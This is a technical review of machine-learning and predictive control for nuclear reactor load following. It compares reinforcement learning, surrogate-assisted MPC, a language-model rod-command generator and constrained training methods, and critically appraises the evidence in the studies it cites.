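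The study used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and gradually changes its policy to increase a numerical reward. The policy set the power of both electrolysers and the amount of solar power allowed onto the grid. It did not move control rods or change the boron concentration. The simulated reactor approaches a requested thermal power with a short delay and a capped ramp rate, and the model does not include xenon or axial offset. The study therefore addresses how to divide a plant's output between products, a higher-level problem than most of the control problems described so far.

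The reward for each hour was

revenue − *λ*<sub>viol</sub>·(violations) − *λ*<sub>Δ*u*</sub>·(change in actions)²

Revenue is the income from electricity and hydrogen minus the cost of power for the second electrolyser. Violations are breaches of limits on fuel, coolant and steam temperatures, steam pressure, and grid voltage and frequency, among others. They are penalised within a weighted sum, so in principle enough revenue could outweigh a violation. The last term discourages abrupt changes and is the closest of the terms to a cost of wear. The sum does not include unused fuel, waste water or payments for reserve.

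After about 200 simulated 48-hour runs, the reward settled near 3.0 million, or roughly $3 million of revenue per run. In the results Olowu and colleagues present, fuel temperature stayed between about 640 and 670 K and all grid voltages remained within their limits. They did not compare the policy with any other controller, so the results show that it learned a workable schedule, but not that the schedule was better than a simple one.

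A rough calculation of what a fixed schedule would earn shows why that matters. Electricity in the study cost between $12 and $57 per MWh, and hydrogen sold for $2 to $4 per kilogram. If an electrolyser needs 40 kWh per kilogram, a plausible value for this technology, a MWh makes 25 kilograms of hydrogen worth $50 to $100, so hydrogen almost always earns more than electricity. A plant that ignored prices and ran both electrolysers at full power would make 17,500 kilograms an hour. With hydrogen at $3 and electricity at $35, it would earn about $63,000 an hour, or $3.0 million in 48 hours. At 45 kWh per kilogram, the total would be $2.7 million. The estimate leaves out the electricity lost by diverting steam, and the plant's limits might forbid such a schedule. Even so, the fixed schedule comes close enough to the learned policy that the study should have compared the two first.

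### Learning or looking ahead

When a learned controller beats a conventional one, part of its advantage may come from planning, which does not require learning. A PID loop responds to the present error, and a fixed rule may respond only to the present price. An ordinary optimiser with tomorrow's auction prices can save fuel in the afternoon for the evening, when power sells for more. To measure what learning adds, researchers would have to give a learned controller and a conventional optimiser the same forecasts, limits and cost function. The difference in performance between that optimiser and a simple rule would show the value of planning.

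*Towards Sustainable Hydrogen Systems* (2026) provides part of such a comparison, for a solar-powered hydrogen plant without a reactor. It covers model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first part of each plan, and reinforcement learning without forecasts. The learned controller still made a good profit, but it mostly reacted to events. Its hydrogen production rose and fell with the sunshine, and it ran the hydrogen store down early and left it nearly empty. A nuclear plant that sold its flexibility this early might have none left for the evening peak.

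The simulator used by Olowu and colleagues drew each hydrogen price at random, so the controller could not gain by anticipating prices. Looking ahead could help only through things that carry over from one hour to the next, such as the battery's charge and the ramp limits. In a real reactor, xenon and the fuel stock also carry over, so looking ahead should help more.

Comparisons with PID control can also mix the benefit of machine learning with the benefit of coordinating actuators. Rivas (2024), in *Development of the Dynamic Operation and Maintenance Optimization Framework*, simulated a gas-cooled reactor with worn components as it repeatedly went from full power to 25% and back. One controller used neural networks to predict the plant's response and searched for the best settings of all the actuators together. It kept every safety-related variable within its threshold 100% of the time,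 against 36% for separate PID loops. Each PID loop adjusted only one actuator, so much of the difference may come from coordination. A comparison with an optimiser that coordinated the same actuators using a conventional physics model would have shown how much the neural networks contributed.

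## Predictive control and the parts of it that are learned

Many industries already use model predictive control (MPC), and none of its parts has to be learned. Designers use machine learning when MPC's planning takes too long, or when they want a controller that does not need to plan.

To set up the problem, engineers divide the coming hours into *N* equal steps. For step *k*, let *x<sub>k</sub>* be the state of the plant at the start, *u<sub>k</sub>* the control action and *w<sub>k</sub>* the forecast demand. The controller looks for the actions *u*<sub>0</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*N*−1</sub> that

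minimise Σ *ℓ*(*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, *u<sub>k</sub>*, *w<sub>k</sub>*)

subject, at every step, to

*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *f*(*x<sub>k</sub>*, *u<sub>k</sub>*, *w<sub>k</sub>*)

*h*(*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, *u<sub>k</sub>*) ≤ 0

with *x*<sub>0</sub> equal to the plant's present state. The cost *ℓ* can contain the same terms as the daily cost function *J*, such as tracking error and rod steps. The function *f* is the plant model, which predicts the next state from the current one. The function *h* expresses the limits. For an axial offset that must stay within 5% of zero, *h* is the size of the offset minus 5%, which is positive only when the plant breaks the limit. If *f* is nonlinear, engineers speak of nonlinear MPC. Reactors usually need it, because the rate at which neutrons burn off xenon depends on power multiplied by the amount of xenon.

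In this form the limits are hard constraints, so the optimiser cannot accept a breach in exchange for a saving elsewhere. But it checks the limits only against the model's predictions. If the model *f* is wrong, a plan that satisfies *h* in the predictions can still breach a limit in the plant.

### One control step

Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization*, set up such a problem for a pressurised water reactor. The plan covers 24 hours in 144 steps of 10 minutes, and the action is the speed of the control rods. Suppose it is 14:00, the reactor is at full power, and the schedule asks for 50% from 15:00 to 23:00. One control step then goes like this:

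1. The controller reads the power, temperatures, axial offset, rod positions and boron concentration. No instrument measures the iodine and xenon in the core, so software estimates them from the reactor's recent power.
2. It loads the demand schedule up to 14:00 tomorrow.
3. It takes a trial plan of 144 rod speeds and simulates the core over the 24 hours. The model calculates the xenon and power in each layer of the core, and the boron concentration that keeps the core's power equal to the turbine's.
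4. It adds up the cost and checks the axial offset at every step. Then it adjusts the plan to lower the cost and simulates again, until the plan stops improving or time runs out.
5. It carries out the first 10 minutes of the best plan.
6. At 14:10 it starts again with new measurements and a horizon that ends at 14:10 tomorrow.

Repeated planning compensates for part of the model's error. For example, if the axial offset at 14:10 is one percentage point away from the prediction, the next plan starts from the measured value.

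This kind of planning is worthwhile because xenon changes slowly but predictably. A planner can prepare for the rise in xenon that follows a cut in power, whereas a PID loop can respond only once xenon has started to move the temperature. A two-hour horizon would be too short, because the plan would end before the xenon peak and might leave the rods in a bad position for it. Planning also requires a demand forecast, and a nuclear plant often has a good one because its owner sells most of the output a day ahead.

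The delay in adjusting boron is another reason to plan ahead. Dupré and Grossetête (2026), in *The OAPS solution*, put the time between injecting water and seeing its effect in the core at about 5 to 15 minutes. In that time, a ramp of 1% of full power a minute changes power by 5 to 15 percentage points. An operator who waits for the axial offset to drift before injecting water is already late, and may then overcorrect and make the offset oscillate.

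The drawback is computing time. Neutron populations change within fractions of a second and xenon over hours, so a solver that follows both has to take very small time steps. In *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2025), a standard solver took about 5 seconds to simulate 24 hours. The 2026 study used a simpler model in which the neutrons are always in balance. Even so, solving 300 planning problems took about a million simulations and 100 hours, or roughly 3,300 simulations and 20 minutes per problem. Most of the simulations probably tested how the objective responds to each of the 144 rod speeds.

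Twenty minutes of computing is twice the length of a control step. In normal running this matters little, because the optimiser can start from its previous plan, shifted by 10 minutes, and make only small changes. But the French grid operator can request a power change with 20 minutes' notice, which may make the old plan useless. The crew would then receive the new plan just as the change was due to begin.

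### Two predictive controllers without learning

Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML Large Load Rejection Event* describes a predictive controller with no learned part, despite its title. When a sodium-cooled reactor suddenly loses its connection to the grid, the controller has to reduce electrical output to about 5%, enough for the plant's own needs, without shutting the reactor down, since a restart is long and complicated. It closes the turbine's steam valve to 20% flow within 10 seconds, sends surplus steam to the condenser, cuts the feedwater and inserts control rods. If its model predicts that a manoeuvre will later break a limit, the controller acts early to prevent that. Reactor power falls in about a minute, and the sodium leaving the core warms by 25°C. Argonne argues that PID control alone is not enough for such an event, but gives no PID result for comparison.

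Framatome, the French reactor supplier, has developed the Operator Assistance Predictive System (OAPS) for much slower manoeuvres. It is mainly for reactors designed to run at constant output, which include eight French reactors and most pressurised water reactors elsewhere. These reactors have a single group of strongly absorbing rods for temperature control, and the crew has to adjust the boron by hand so that the rods do not move far and disturb the axial offset. The pumps typically deliver at most 10 kg of pure water or 3 kg of borated water a second. As a result, according to Dupré and Grossetête, such a reactor can in theory ramp at 1–2% of full power a minute early in the fuel cycle, but at only 0.1–0.3% when 80% of the cycle has passed. At those later rates, going from 50% to full power takes roughly three to eight hours. Most French reactors have a second group of weakly absorbing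 rods, which allows up to 5% a minute.

OAPS advises the crew but does not operate any equipment. It displays recommended injection rates, turbine power targets and ramp rates, with a 24-hour forecast, and suggests a change at most once every 10 minutes. In a product sheet, Framatome (2025) calls it an "operator aid" and says an automatic version would require changes to the core control system. The advisory version needs only minor changes to existing equipment.

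Neither document names a plant where OAPS is in use. The product sheet's customer list, which includes four reactors in Germany, one in Switzerland and one in Spain, covers Framatome's flexible-operation control systems in general. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, so the four German entries probably refer to older products. The public record for OAPS itself consists of simulator tests. In 2021, Framatome's developers tested the OAPS standard strategy, which keeps the axial offset near its reference, on a full-plant simulator. Two certified operators used OAPS on an EDF simulator in 2023.

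Dupré and Grossetête have since tested three more strategies on a simpler simulator. One finds the fastest ramps that the limits allow. Another cancels a xenon swing by first making the axial offset worse, which brings the iodine in the two halves of the core back into balance sooner. A PID loop on axial offset would not do this, because it always acts to reduce the present error. The iodine and xenon imbalances settled about 50% faster with this strategy than with the standard one.

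The third strategy let the axial offset drift within a much wider band at 50% power, which reduced the water and boron injected over a day by about 25%. A plant could make this saving only if its operating limits permitted the wider band. The benchmark for the last two strategies was OAPS's own standard strategy, so the results do not show how much better OAPS is than an experienced crew.

### Where learning can enter

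| Learned part | What it computes | Role left for the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | A fast prediction of the plant's response | Searches for a plan, with the learned model in place of *f* |
| Policy trained by behaviour cloning | The action the optimiser would have chosen | Supplies the training examples |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | An action that led to high reward in simulation | None |
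| Language-model-style network | A command, written out as a string of numbers | None |

Researchers have studied neural networks for reactor control since at least the 1990s. In *Deep Surrogate Models for Multi-dimensional Regression of Reactor Power*, Dave, Wilson and Sun (2020) built neural surrogates so that an autonomous controller could respond within milliseconds. Rivas's controller for a gas-cooled reactor also belongs in the first row of the table.

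Some designs don't fit a single row of the table. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID control* leaves the PID controller in place and adds a learned signal to its output during fast ramps of 9–15% a minute. The signal helps control the steam generator's outlet temperature, and the PID loop corrects the remaining error.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert controller. Its characteristic weakness is that a small copying error can take the plant into a state the expert never visited, where the policy has no example to follow. The examples also take a lot of computation to produce, since each one requires solving a planning problem.

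### Surrogates that speed up the search

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slower simulation, and it can be a neural network or a simplified physics model. The microreactor prototype in *GURU* (2026), a design of about 100 kW, uses simplified physics. Its developers ran detailed simulations of the core at different angles of the control drums, which are rotating cylinders with an absorbing side and a reflecting side. They fitted smooth curves to the results and used the curves in equations that treat the core as a single point. The resulting model is fast enough for MPC, but it cannot represent axial offset because it does not distinguish the upper and lower halves of the core.

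The 2025 study by Beja-Battais and colleagues tried two learned surrogates of a core divided into six layers. One was a transformer, a neural network that relates all the items in a sequence to one another. It predicted the neutron flux and left the slower variables to a conventional solver. With it, a 24-hour simulation took about 4 milliseconds instead of 5 seconds. The other, built from decision trees, predicted every variable but took about as long as a conventional solver. The study compared both surrogates only with that solver and did not use them in a controller.

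The decision-tree model also showed how errors build up when each prediction is the input for the next. Over 24 hours, the largest errors were in xenon, although xenon is easy to predict over a short interval. In a plan of 144 steps, an error of 0.05 percentage points of axial offset per step, always in the same direction, would add up to 7.2 points if nothing damped it. This exceeds the 5 points between the middle of a ±5% band and its edge.

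The search can make such errors more harmful. An optimiser looks for the plan with the best predicted performance, and some plans are predicted to perform well only because the surrogate is wrong about them. A surrogate that is accurate on average can therefore be inaccurate for the plan the optimiser picks.

In their 2026 study, Beja-Battais and colleagues used a surrogate model only to find a starting plan for the optimiser. They trained the surrogate, a small transformer, on simulated 24-hour manoeuvres, generating 10,000 of them in less than an hour. The optimiser first searches with the surrogate, which is 100 to 500 times faster than the full model, for up to 5% of the available time. It then starts its normal search with the full model from the resulting plan. The axial offset limit is a soft constraint in the first search, where the optimiser can exceed it but incurs a penalty, and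 a hard constraint in the second.

The study tested sudden schedule changes in 20 simulated runs. The table compares the plan's cost with the cost reached by a search that started from no rod movement, after the same number of rounds with the full model.

| Starting plan | Median after 5 rounds | Median after 20 rounds | Worst run after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous plan, shifted | 31% lower | 21% lower | 355% higher |
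| Surrogate's plan, 1% of the time | 86% lower | 85% lower | 510% higher |
| Surrogate's plan, 5% of the time | 91% lower | 86% lower | 70% higher |

The median result with a starting plan from behaviour cloning fell between those with the shifted plan and the surrogate's plan. The comparison did not include PID control, but it included a serious conventional competitor, since shifting the previous plan is standard practice in MPC. Every method used the same forecast, limits, cost function and final optimiser, so the differences come from the starting plan alone. They measure how quickly the optimiser finds a good plan, not how much better a reactor would run if the optimiser had unlimited time.

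Before correction by the full model, the surrogate's plans broke the axial-offset limit in 35% of runs, even with 5% of the time spent on them. This fell to 5% after five rounds of correction, and after ten it was zero, as it was for every other starting plan. A controller that applied the surrogate's plans directly would therefore often have broken the limit, as calculated with the full model.

The surrogate also has to be accurate for the method to help. Two simpler types of network predicted the core poorly, and after five rounds the median cost was about 70% higher when starting from their plans than when starting without a plan. The transformer gave no reliable gain when trained on a tenth of the data.

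Beja-Battais and colleagues argue that the method is inherently safe because a bad starting plan can only slow down the search. That holds if the optimiser has time to finish, or if the software does not display plans that still break a limit. The full model is also simplified, with six layers and no horizontal detail, so a plan that meets the limits in the model may still break them in the plant.

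### Reinforcement learning on a microreactor

Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the optimiser and trained policies to control the Holos-Quad, a design for a gas-cooled reactor that fits in a shipping container and has eight control drums around its core. Developers of small reactors for remote places are interested in automatic control because a large operating crew would cost too much. Idaho National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy funded the work, according to the University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025).

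The simulator treats the core as a single point and includes the effects of temperature and xenon. In one version, a single policy turned all eight drums. In another, each drum had its own policy, and all eight policies learned from the same reactor state. James (2025), in *Machine Learning Could Enable Automated Microreactor Control*, reports that the second version trained at least twice as fast and performed about as well. A single-point model cannot show whether drums at different angles would concentrate power on one side of the core.

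In short runs with fast ramps, reinforcement learning had less than half the tracking error of a PID controller, with similar or less drum movement. In very long runs PID was slightly better, although the learned policy stayed within 1% of the requested power after training only on short runs. PID may have done better there because its integral term removes slow drifts like those caused by xenon. James also writes that separate policies needed "up to 150% lower" effort to move the drums than PID. That cannot be literally true, since a 100% reduction would mean the drums never moved. It may mean that PID used two and a half times as much effort.

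James does not say how carefully the researchers tuned the PID controller or whether both controllers had the same information about coming demand, and he does not list a predictive controller among those tested. The result therefore supports only the claim that a learned policy can track fast ramps better than one particular PID controller in a simple simulation. The team wants to check the policies against more detailed physics before any experiment.

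Reinforcement learning can fail in ways that a tracking score does not show. If the reward counts only tracking error, training does not penalise heavy use of the drums or operation close to a limit. The policy can also learn to exploit simulator flaws that do not exist in a real reactor. Unlike an optimiser, a trained policy does not check its action against *h* before the plant carries it out, unless engineers add a separate check.

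### A language model that writes rod commands

In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to produce commands for control rods. They started from SmolLM2-360M, a small general-purpose model with 360 million adjustable weights. Each training example was a line of eight numbers: the initial power, the target power, and six values giving the positions, timing and speeds of two groups of rods. The examples came from KOMODO, an open-source simulator of pressurised water reactors.

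In training, the model first learned to write valid rod commands without any information about power, and then learned which commands went with which change of power. For the test, Lee and colleagues gave it a target, ran its command unchanged in KOMODO, and compared the final power with the target. They repeated this 2,000 times for each size of training set.

When the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the share of runs in which the final power was within 1% of the target rose from 6.0% to 92.0%, and the average error fell from 10.05% to 0.61%. With the larger set, 97.4% of runs were within 5% of the target and none missed by more than 10%. After the same kind of training on a second, simpler simulator, the model succeeded in more than 94% of runs.

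These rates are high for a language model but not for a reactor controller. A reactor that reduces power twice a day and returns to full power each time makes four power changes daily. If 2.6% of those changes missed by more than 5%, a miss that large would occur about every ten days.

The task is also much easier than load following. Every run began with the rods in the same positions. The model issued one command and received no measurements while the reactor carried it out. Lee and colleagues call the test "closed-loop" because a simulator executes the command, but control engineers normally reserve the term for a controller that keeps responding to measurements. Success depended only on final power, so a command could succeed even if it pushed the axial offset outside its band.

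To justify the two-phase training, Lee and colleagues compared the model with a version that skipped the first phase. That version almost never succeeded, and its average error exceeded 100%. The comparison shows that the first phase matters, but not that a language model is a good tool for the job. A sensible benchmark would be a simple search with the same simulator. If one group of rods moves and power rises steadily as it withdraws, a program can find the right position by repeatedly halving the range of possible positions, which would take about eight simulations for 180 rod steps.

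In 76% of test runs, Lee and colleagues' model moved only the second group of rods, although just 30% of the training examples did so. They interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to prefer reliable strategies, but the training contained no reward for reliability. The model also reproduced the examples that used this group alone more accurately than the others, so it may have favored this strategy simply because it was the easiest to learn. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rods' fixed starting positions influenced the choice. Operators might still avoid the strategy to limit wear on one group's drives or to protect the axial offset.

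The particular danger with a language model is that it can write a command that looks valid but has the wrong effect. Lee and colleagues cite tests in which general-purpose models that interpret images and text answered only 50–53% of basic physics questions correctly. They present their own model as one possible component of a larger system with independent checks, and say they have not tested it with faulty sensors or under abnormal conditions. The model also gives no estimate of its own uncertainty, so a supervisor would have to simulate each command to tell whether it will hit the target or miss by 8%.

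## Putting limits into the training of a controller

A trained policy does not check its own actions, so it can learn the limits only during training. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each breach, as Olowu and colleagues did. But a policy that maximises the reward will then breach a limit whenever the reward gained by doing so exceeds the penalty.

Suppose a reactor can produce an extra 20 MW for 30 minutes by letting a temperature rise past its operating limit, and the penalty for doing so is €600. At €50 per MWh, the extra 10 MWh earns €500, so the best policy keeps to the limit. At €80 per MWh, it earns €800, so the best policy exceeds the limit. Whether the limit is kept therefore depends on the price of electricity, even though the temperature the metal can withstand is the same at either price.

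A larger penalty can make breaches rarer. Let *G* be the most a policy could gain per run by ignoring the limit, compared with the best policy that always keeps it, and let *F* be the penalty for a run with any breach. A policy that breaks the limit in a share *q* of runs gains at most *G* and loses *qF* to penalties on average. It can be the best policy only if *qF* is no greater than *G*, so *q* is at most *G*/*F*. If *G* is €1,000, a penalty of €100,000 keeps breaches to at most 1% of runs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a more general result of this kind. But engineers have to know *G* in advance, and the result assumes that training finds the best policy.

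Large penalties make the best policy harder to find. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated four-legged robot trained with a penalty of 1 earned reward but ignored the limit, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) suggests that a large penalty outweighs the small reward a policy earns early in training, so training may settle on any policy that avoids the penalty. A reactor controller trained this way could end up hardly changing power at all.

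### Constraints and multipliers

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a decision process, with states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A constrained decision process adds a cost *C* and a budget *d*. Training then looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>*R*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*)]

subject to E[Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*(*s<sub>t</sub>*)] ≤ *d*

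Here *s<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* are the state and action at step *t*, E is the average over many runs, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If *C* is 1 at each step in breach and 0 otherwise, the budget roughly caps the average number of steps in breach per run. Extra revenue can no longer offset breaches beyond the budget. However, a controller that is in breach for 100 steps in one run out of 100 uses the same budget as one that is in breach for one step in every run.

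A chance constraint instead limits the probability that a run contains any breach:

Pr[the limits hold at every step] ≥ 1 − *ε*

A chance constraint sets a minimum feasibility rate, which suits a limit with no time allowance. It is hard to train on directly because each run either breaches the limit or does not, and a small improvement in the policy usually doesn't change that outcome. Researchers therefore often cap the average number of steps in breach instead, setting the cap low enough that meeting it also satisfies the chance constraint.

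To enforce the cap, they use a Lagrange multiplier, *λ*, which is a penalty that the training algorithm adjusts. The policy learns to maximise *R* − *λC*, while a second rule updates the multiplier:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(average cost − *d*))

The constant *η* sets how quickly *λ* rises when breaches exceed the budget and falls when they are below it. In the example above, *λ* would rise from €600 to more than €800 if power often sold for €80 in the training runs. But the controller could still breach the limit at a price of €200 if that price never occurred in training.

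Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, tested both methods on a classification task that required one of the model's outputs to average 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties covering six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within one percentage point of 70%. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried did. They also give a simple mathematical example in which no fixed penalty can produce the right answer, for the same reason that no weighting of tracking error against rod steps could make a controller pick schedule C. In that example, a multiplier produced the right answer only after they damped its updates.

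### Argonne's salt-cooled reactor

Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning tracked power better than PID controllers with fixed settings. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, an early study from Argonne, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) examined whether a learned controller could also keep to limits. They simulated a 320 MW reactor with pebble fuel and molten-salt coolant. The salt in the primary circuit heats a second salt circuit, which supplies the steam generator. Three PID loops control the reactor's power and the core's inlet and outlet temperatures by adjusting reactivity and the two circuits' pumps. This leaves no actuator for the temperatures in the secondary circuit, which drift whenever power changes.

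To reduce thermal stress, Sun and colleagues set a minimum temperature for the salt entering the heat exchanger and a maximum for the salt leaving it. In slides from an earlier stage of the project, *Reinforcement Learning for Performance Optimization*, Dave, Sun and colleagues (2023) say that the penalties for breaking such limits represent wear and tear. The limits were therefore set by the designers and not taken from technical specifications.

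The policy adjusts the power setpoint of the PID loops. Its inputs include the plant's temperatures and flows, the demand, and the current values of both limits. In tests where the limits changed during the run, the policy adapted without retraining.

Argonne's full physics model of the plant is far too slow for training. According to Dave and colleagues, it needs about 16 hours to simulate 1,000 seconds. Training took 21,600 runs of roughly 5,000 seconds each, which would have meant about 200 years of computing. Sun and colleagues therefore fitted a simpler set of equations to the full model's output and trained on this reduced model as follows:

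1. Both multipliers start at zero, so at first the policy learns only to follow demand.
2. In each round, 36 copies of the reduced reactor follow different random demand curves. The reward at each step is the tracking reward minus the multiplier of any limit in breach.
3. The algorithm changes the policy to increase this reward. It uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that keeps each change small.
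4. More slowly, it compares the breaches of each limit with the budget. If a limit is over budget, its multiplier rises. Otherwise the multiplier stays where it is.
5. The algorithm repeats this for 600 rounds.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* had already used a slower update for the multiplier, which gives the policy time to adapt to one penalty before it faces a higher one. Sun and colleagues added the rule that a multiplier can never fall, so that the policy would not swing between keeping the limits and breaking them. However, a multiplier that rises too far stays too high and may make the policy needlessly cautious.

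They tested the resulting policy on 30 new runs and compared it with policies trained on fixed penalties. The score in the table is the tracking reward minus the number of breaches, so values closer to zero are better.

| Penalty for each step in breach | Share of time in breach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned multipliers | 0.15% | −252 |
| 0.1 | 36.98% | −1,600 |
| 0.2 | 9.23% | −746 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
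| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |

The learned multipliers did best on both measures, but a fixed penalty of 0.4 came close. In a run of 2,250 steps, the controller was in breach for 3.4 steps with the learned multipliers and 7.4 with the fixed penalty. Sun and colleagues give one figure per setting and no spread over repeated trainings. A higher penalty should reduce breaches, but there were more at 0.5 than at 0.4, so chance in training may account for differences of this size. The table is good evidence that a small penalty fails, but weaker evidence that a learned multiplier beats a well-chosen fixed one, although learning the multiplier does save the search for a good value.

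The choice of neural network made a much larger difference. With the same algorithm but a network that has a memory of earlier steps, the policy breached the limits 7.96% of the time. Sun and colleagues think the memory slowed the policy's response to changes in the limits.

They also compared the policy with a reference governor, a separate component that adjusts the requested power to keep the reactor within its limits. In the plotted run, the inlet temperature fell slightly below its minimum under the governor but stayed above it under the policy. This one run cannot establish which approach is better, because they report no breach rate for the governor and a slightly wider safety margin might have prevented the breach.

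### What 0.15% implies for a whole run

Sun and colleagues state their goal as a chance constraint, which requires all *K* limits to hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − *Kδ*, where *δ* is small. To make this trainable, they use the union bound. Under this rule, the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any breach in a run is no greater than the average number of breaches per run, counted across all steps and limits. If training keeps the average for each limit below *δ*, the chance constraint is met.

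The derivation is correct, but the trained policy does not meet the condition it requires. The policy is in breach for 0.15% of a run's 2,250 steps, or about 3.4 steps on average. The bound then limits the probability of a breach to at most 3.4, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee a 95% feasibility rate, the average would have to be at most 0.05 steps per run, almost 70 times lower.

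Sun and colleagues do not say how many of the 30 test runs were free of breaches, so the true feasibility rate could be high or low. The runs contained about 100 steps in breach altogether. If these all fell in one run, the feasibility rate was 97%, and if every run had three or four, it was zero. Even 30 clean runs would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 10% of such runs contain a breach. Sun and colleagues classify their method as one in which constraint satisfaction is "encouraged", which is a fair description of the result.

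### From the reduced model to the full one

Sun and colleagues then trained a new policy with finer time steps and connected it to the full physics model. As a precaution, they capped how much its action could change from one step to the next. The policy followed demand closely until the inlet temperature approached its limit. It then stopped following demand and its actions began to oscillate, which made other plant variables unstable too.

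Sun and colleagues trace the oscillations to the data used to build the reduced model, which came from smooth load changes and lacked the abrupt corrections that a policy makes near a limit. In the full model, a sudden change in reactivity can make power grow or shrink exponentially, and they suspect that the reduced model misses this. The policy had therefore learned to make small, quick adjustments that were harmless in training but destabilising in the full model. The failure appeared at the limit, where the policy had to do more than follow demand. The oscillations are evidence against the paper's conclusion that the test "suggests its efficacy in real-world scenarios", and the paper reports no breach rate for the full model.

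### Whether the policy will keep the limit in the plant

The case for relying on constrained training can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. The training objective contains the limit.
2. Training finds a policy that keeps the limit in the simulator.
3. The simulator behaves like the plant.
4. The plant's operation resembles the training runs.

If all four were exactly true, the policy would keep the limit in the plant. In published work, each is true only in part.

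The training objective usually contains an average, but an operating limit applies at every moment. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that enforcing a limit in every state requires a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. A second neural network can supply these multipliers, but with the standard update it oscillates severely during training. They stabilised it by training it towards calculated target values, and report better safety and higher reward than competing methods. No algorithm can include a limit on a quantity that the simulator cannot calculate, such as axial offset in a single-point model.

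Training also often fails to meet the constraint. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a heat pump that had to keep a simulated house within a temperature range, with a violation budget of zero. Some simulations began outside the range, so no policy could meet that budget. In all ten training runs the multiplier rose to its cap of 100, which turned the intended hard constraint into a penalty of 100. Policies trained with a fixed penalty of 100 from the start violated the range less than those whose multiplier had risen to 100.

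A reactor run that starts within its limits avoids this problem, provided some sequence of actions can keep it there. But Argonne's multipliers also can only rise, and the final policy still broke the limits occasionally. If the budget had been small enough to guarantee anything, the multipliers would have kept rising for as long as training continued.

Liebeskind and colleagues also gave the task to a predictive controller with a hard constraint. The constrained policies violated the range more than this controller did and used about 20% more energy. The predictive controller had better information, including exact forecasts of the heat given off inside the house, but it needed about four seconds per decision, compared with 22 microseconds for a policy.

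In *Learning When to Act* (2026), which covers small control tasks, the violation rate with a multiplier was 8% for a pendulum and 35% for a simulated quadrotor at the best point in training, but rose to 43% and 59%, respectively, by the end. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces such swings by treating the multiplier as a control problem and correcting for disturbances, but the method has been tested only in simulation.

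Argonne's transfer test is direct evidence against assuming that the simulator behaves like the plant, since even a more detailed simulator differed enough to cause trouble. A common remedy is to train on many versions of the simulator with varied parameters. *SPiDR* (2025) warns that this "is not always safe", because a policy can stay within its budget for constraint violations on average over the simulators and exceed it in the real system. Its own method calculates an upper limit on violations in the real system and trains the policy to keep that limit within the budget. The guarantee then depends on how well the differences among the simulators reflect their differences from the real system.

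Argonne's test runs used the same reduced model and the same kind of random demand curves as its training runs, so they did not show how the controller would handle conditions unlike its training. They also lasted about an hour and a half, too short for a xenon transient to develop. Averaging over training runs can also hide breaches in rare conditions. If one training run in 1,000 has an unusually steep power cut and the policy then spends 300 steps in breach, the average rises by only 0.3 steps per run. If the grid operator began to request such cuts every week, the plant would break the limit every week.

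Ramirez and colleagues accept that multipliers can oscillate or diverge, and that a constraint met in training may fail on new data. They argue that fixed penalties have the same weaknesses, but that these are harder to see. A constraint states the required level, so anyone can check whether the policy meets it, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. A multiplier that keeps growing is also a warning that the constraint may be impossible to meet.

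This is a good reason to prefer constraints to penalties when training a reactor policy, and Argonne's table supports it, since a poorly chosen penalty left the reactor outside its limits more than a third of the time. But it does not supply the missing premises. A policy that has learned to stay away from a limit should need fewer corrections from other equipment, but the evidence so far does not justify removing that equipment.

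### Later reactor studies

Most later reactor controllers do not rely on constrained training alone. *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control* (Park, 2026) combines it with PID control and a safety filter that corrects actions before they reach the plant. The simulated reactor is a small pressurised water design of 160 MW thermal power, with limits on the margin to the boiling crisis, the cladding temperature and the rate of power change. Training with zero tolerance for violations from the start was unstable, so Park first had the policy copy a PID controller, which cut its initial violation rate from 45% to 3%, and then tightened the limits gradually.

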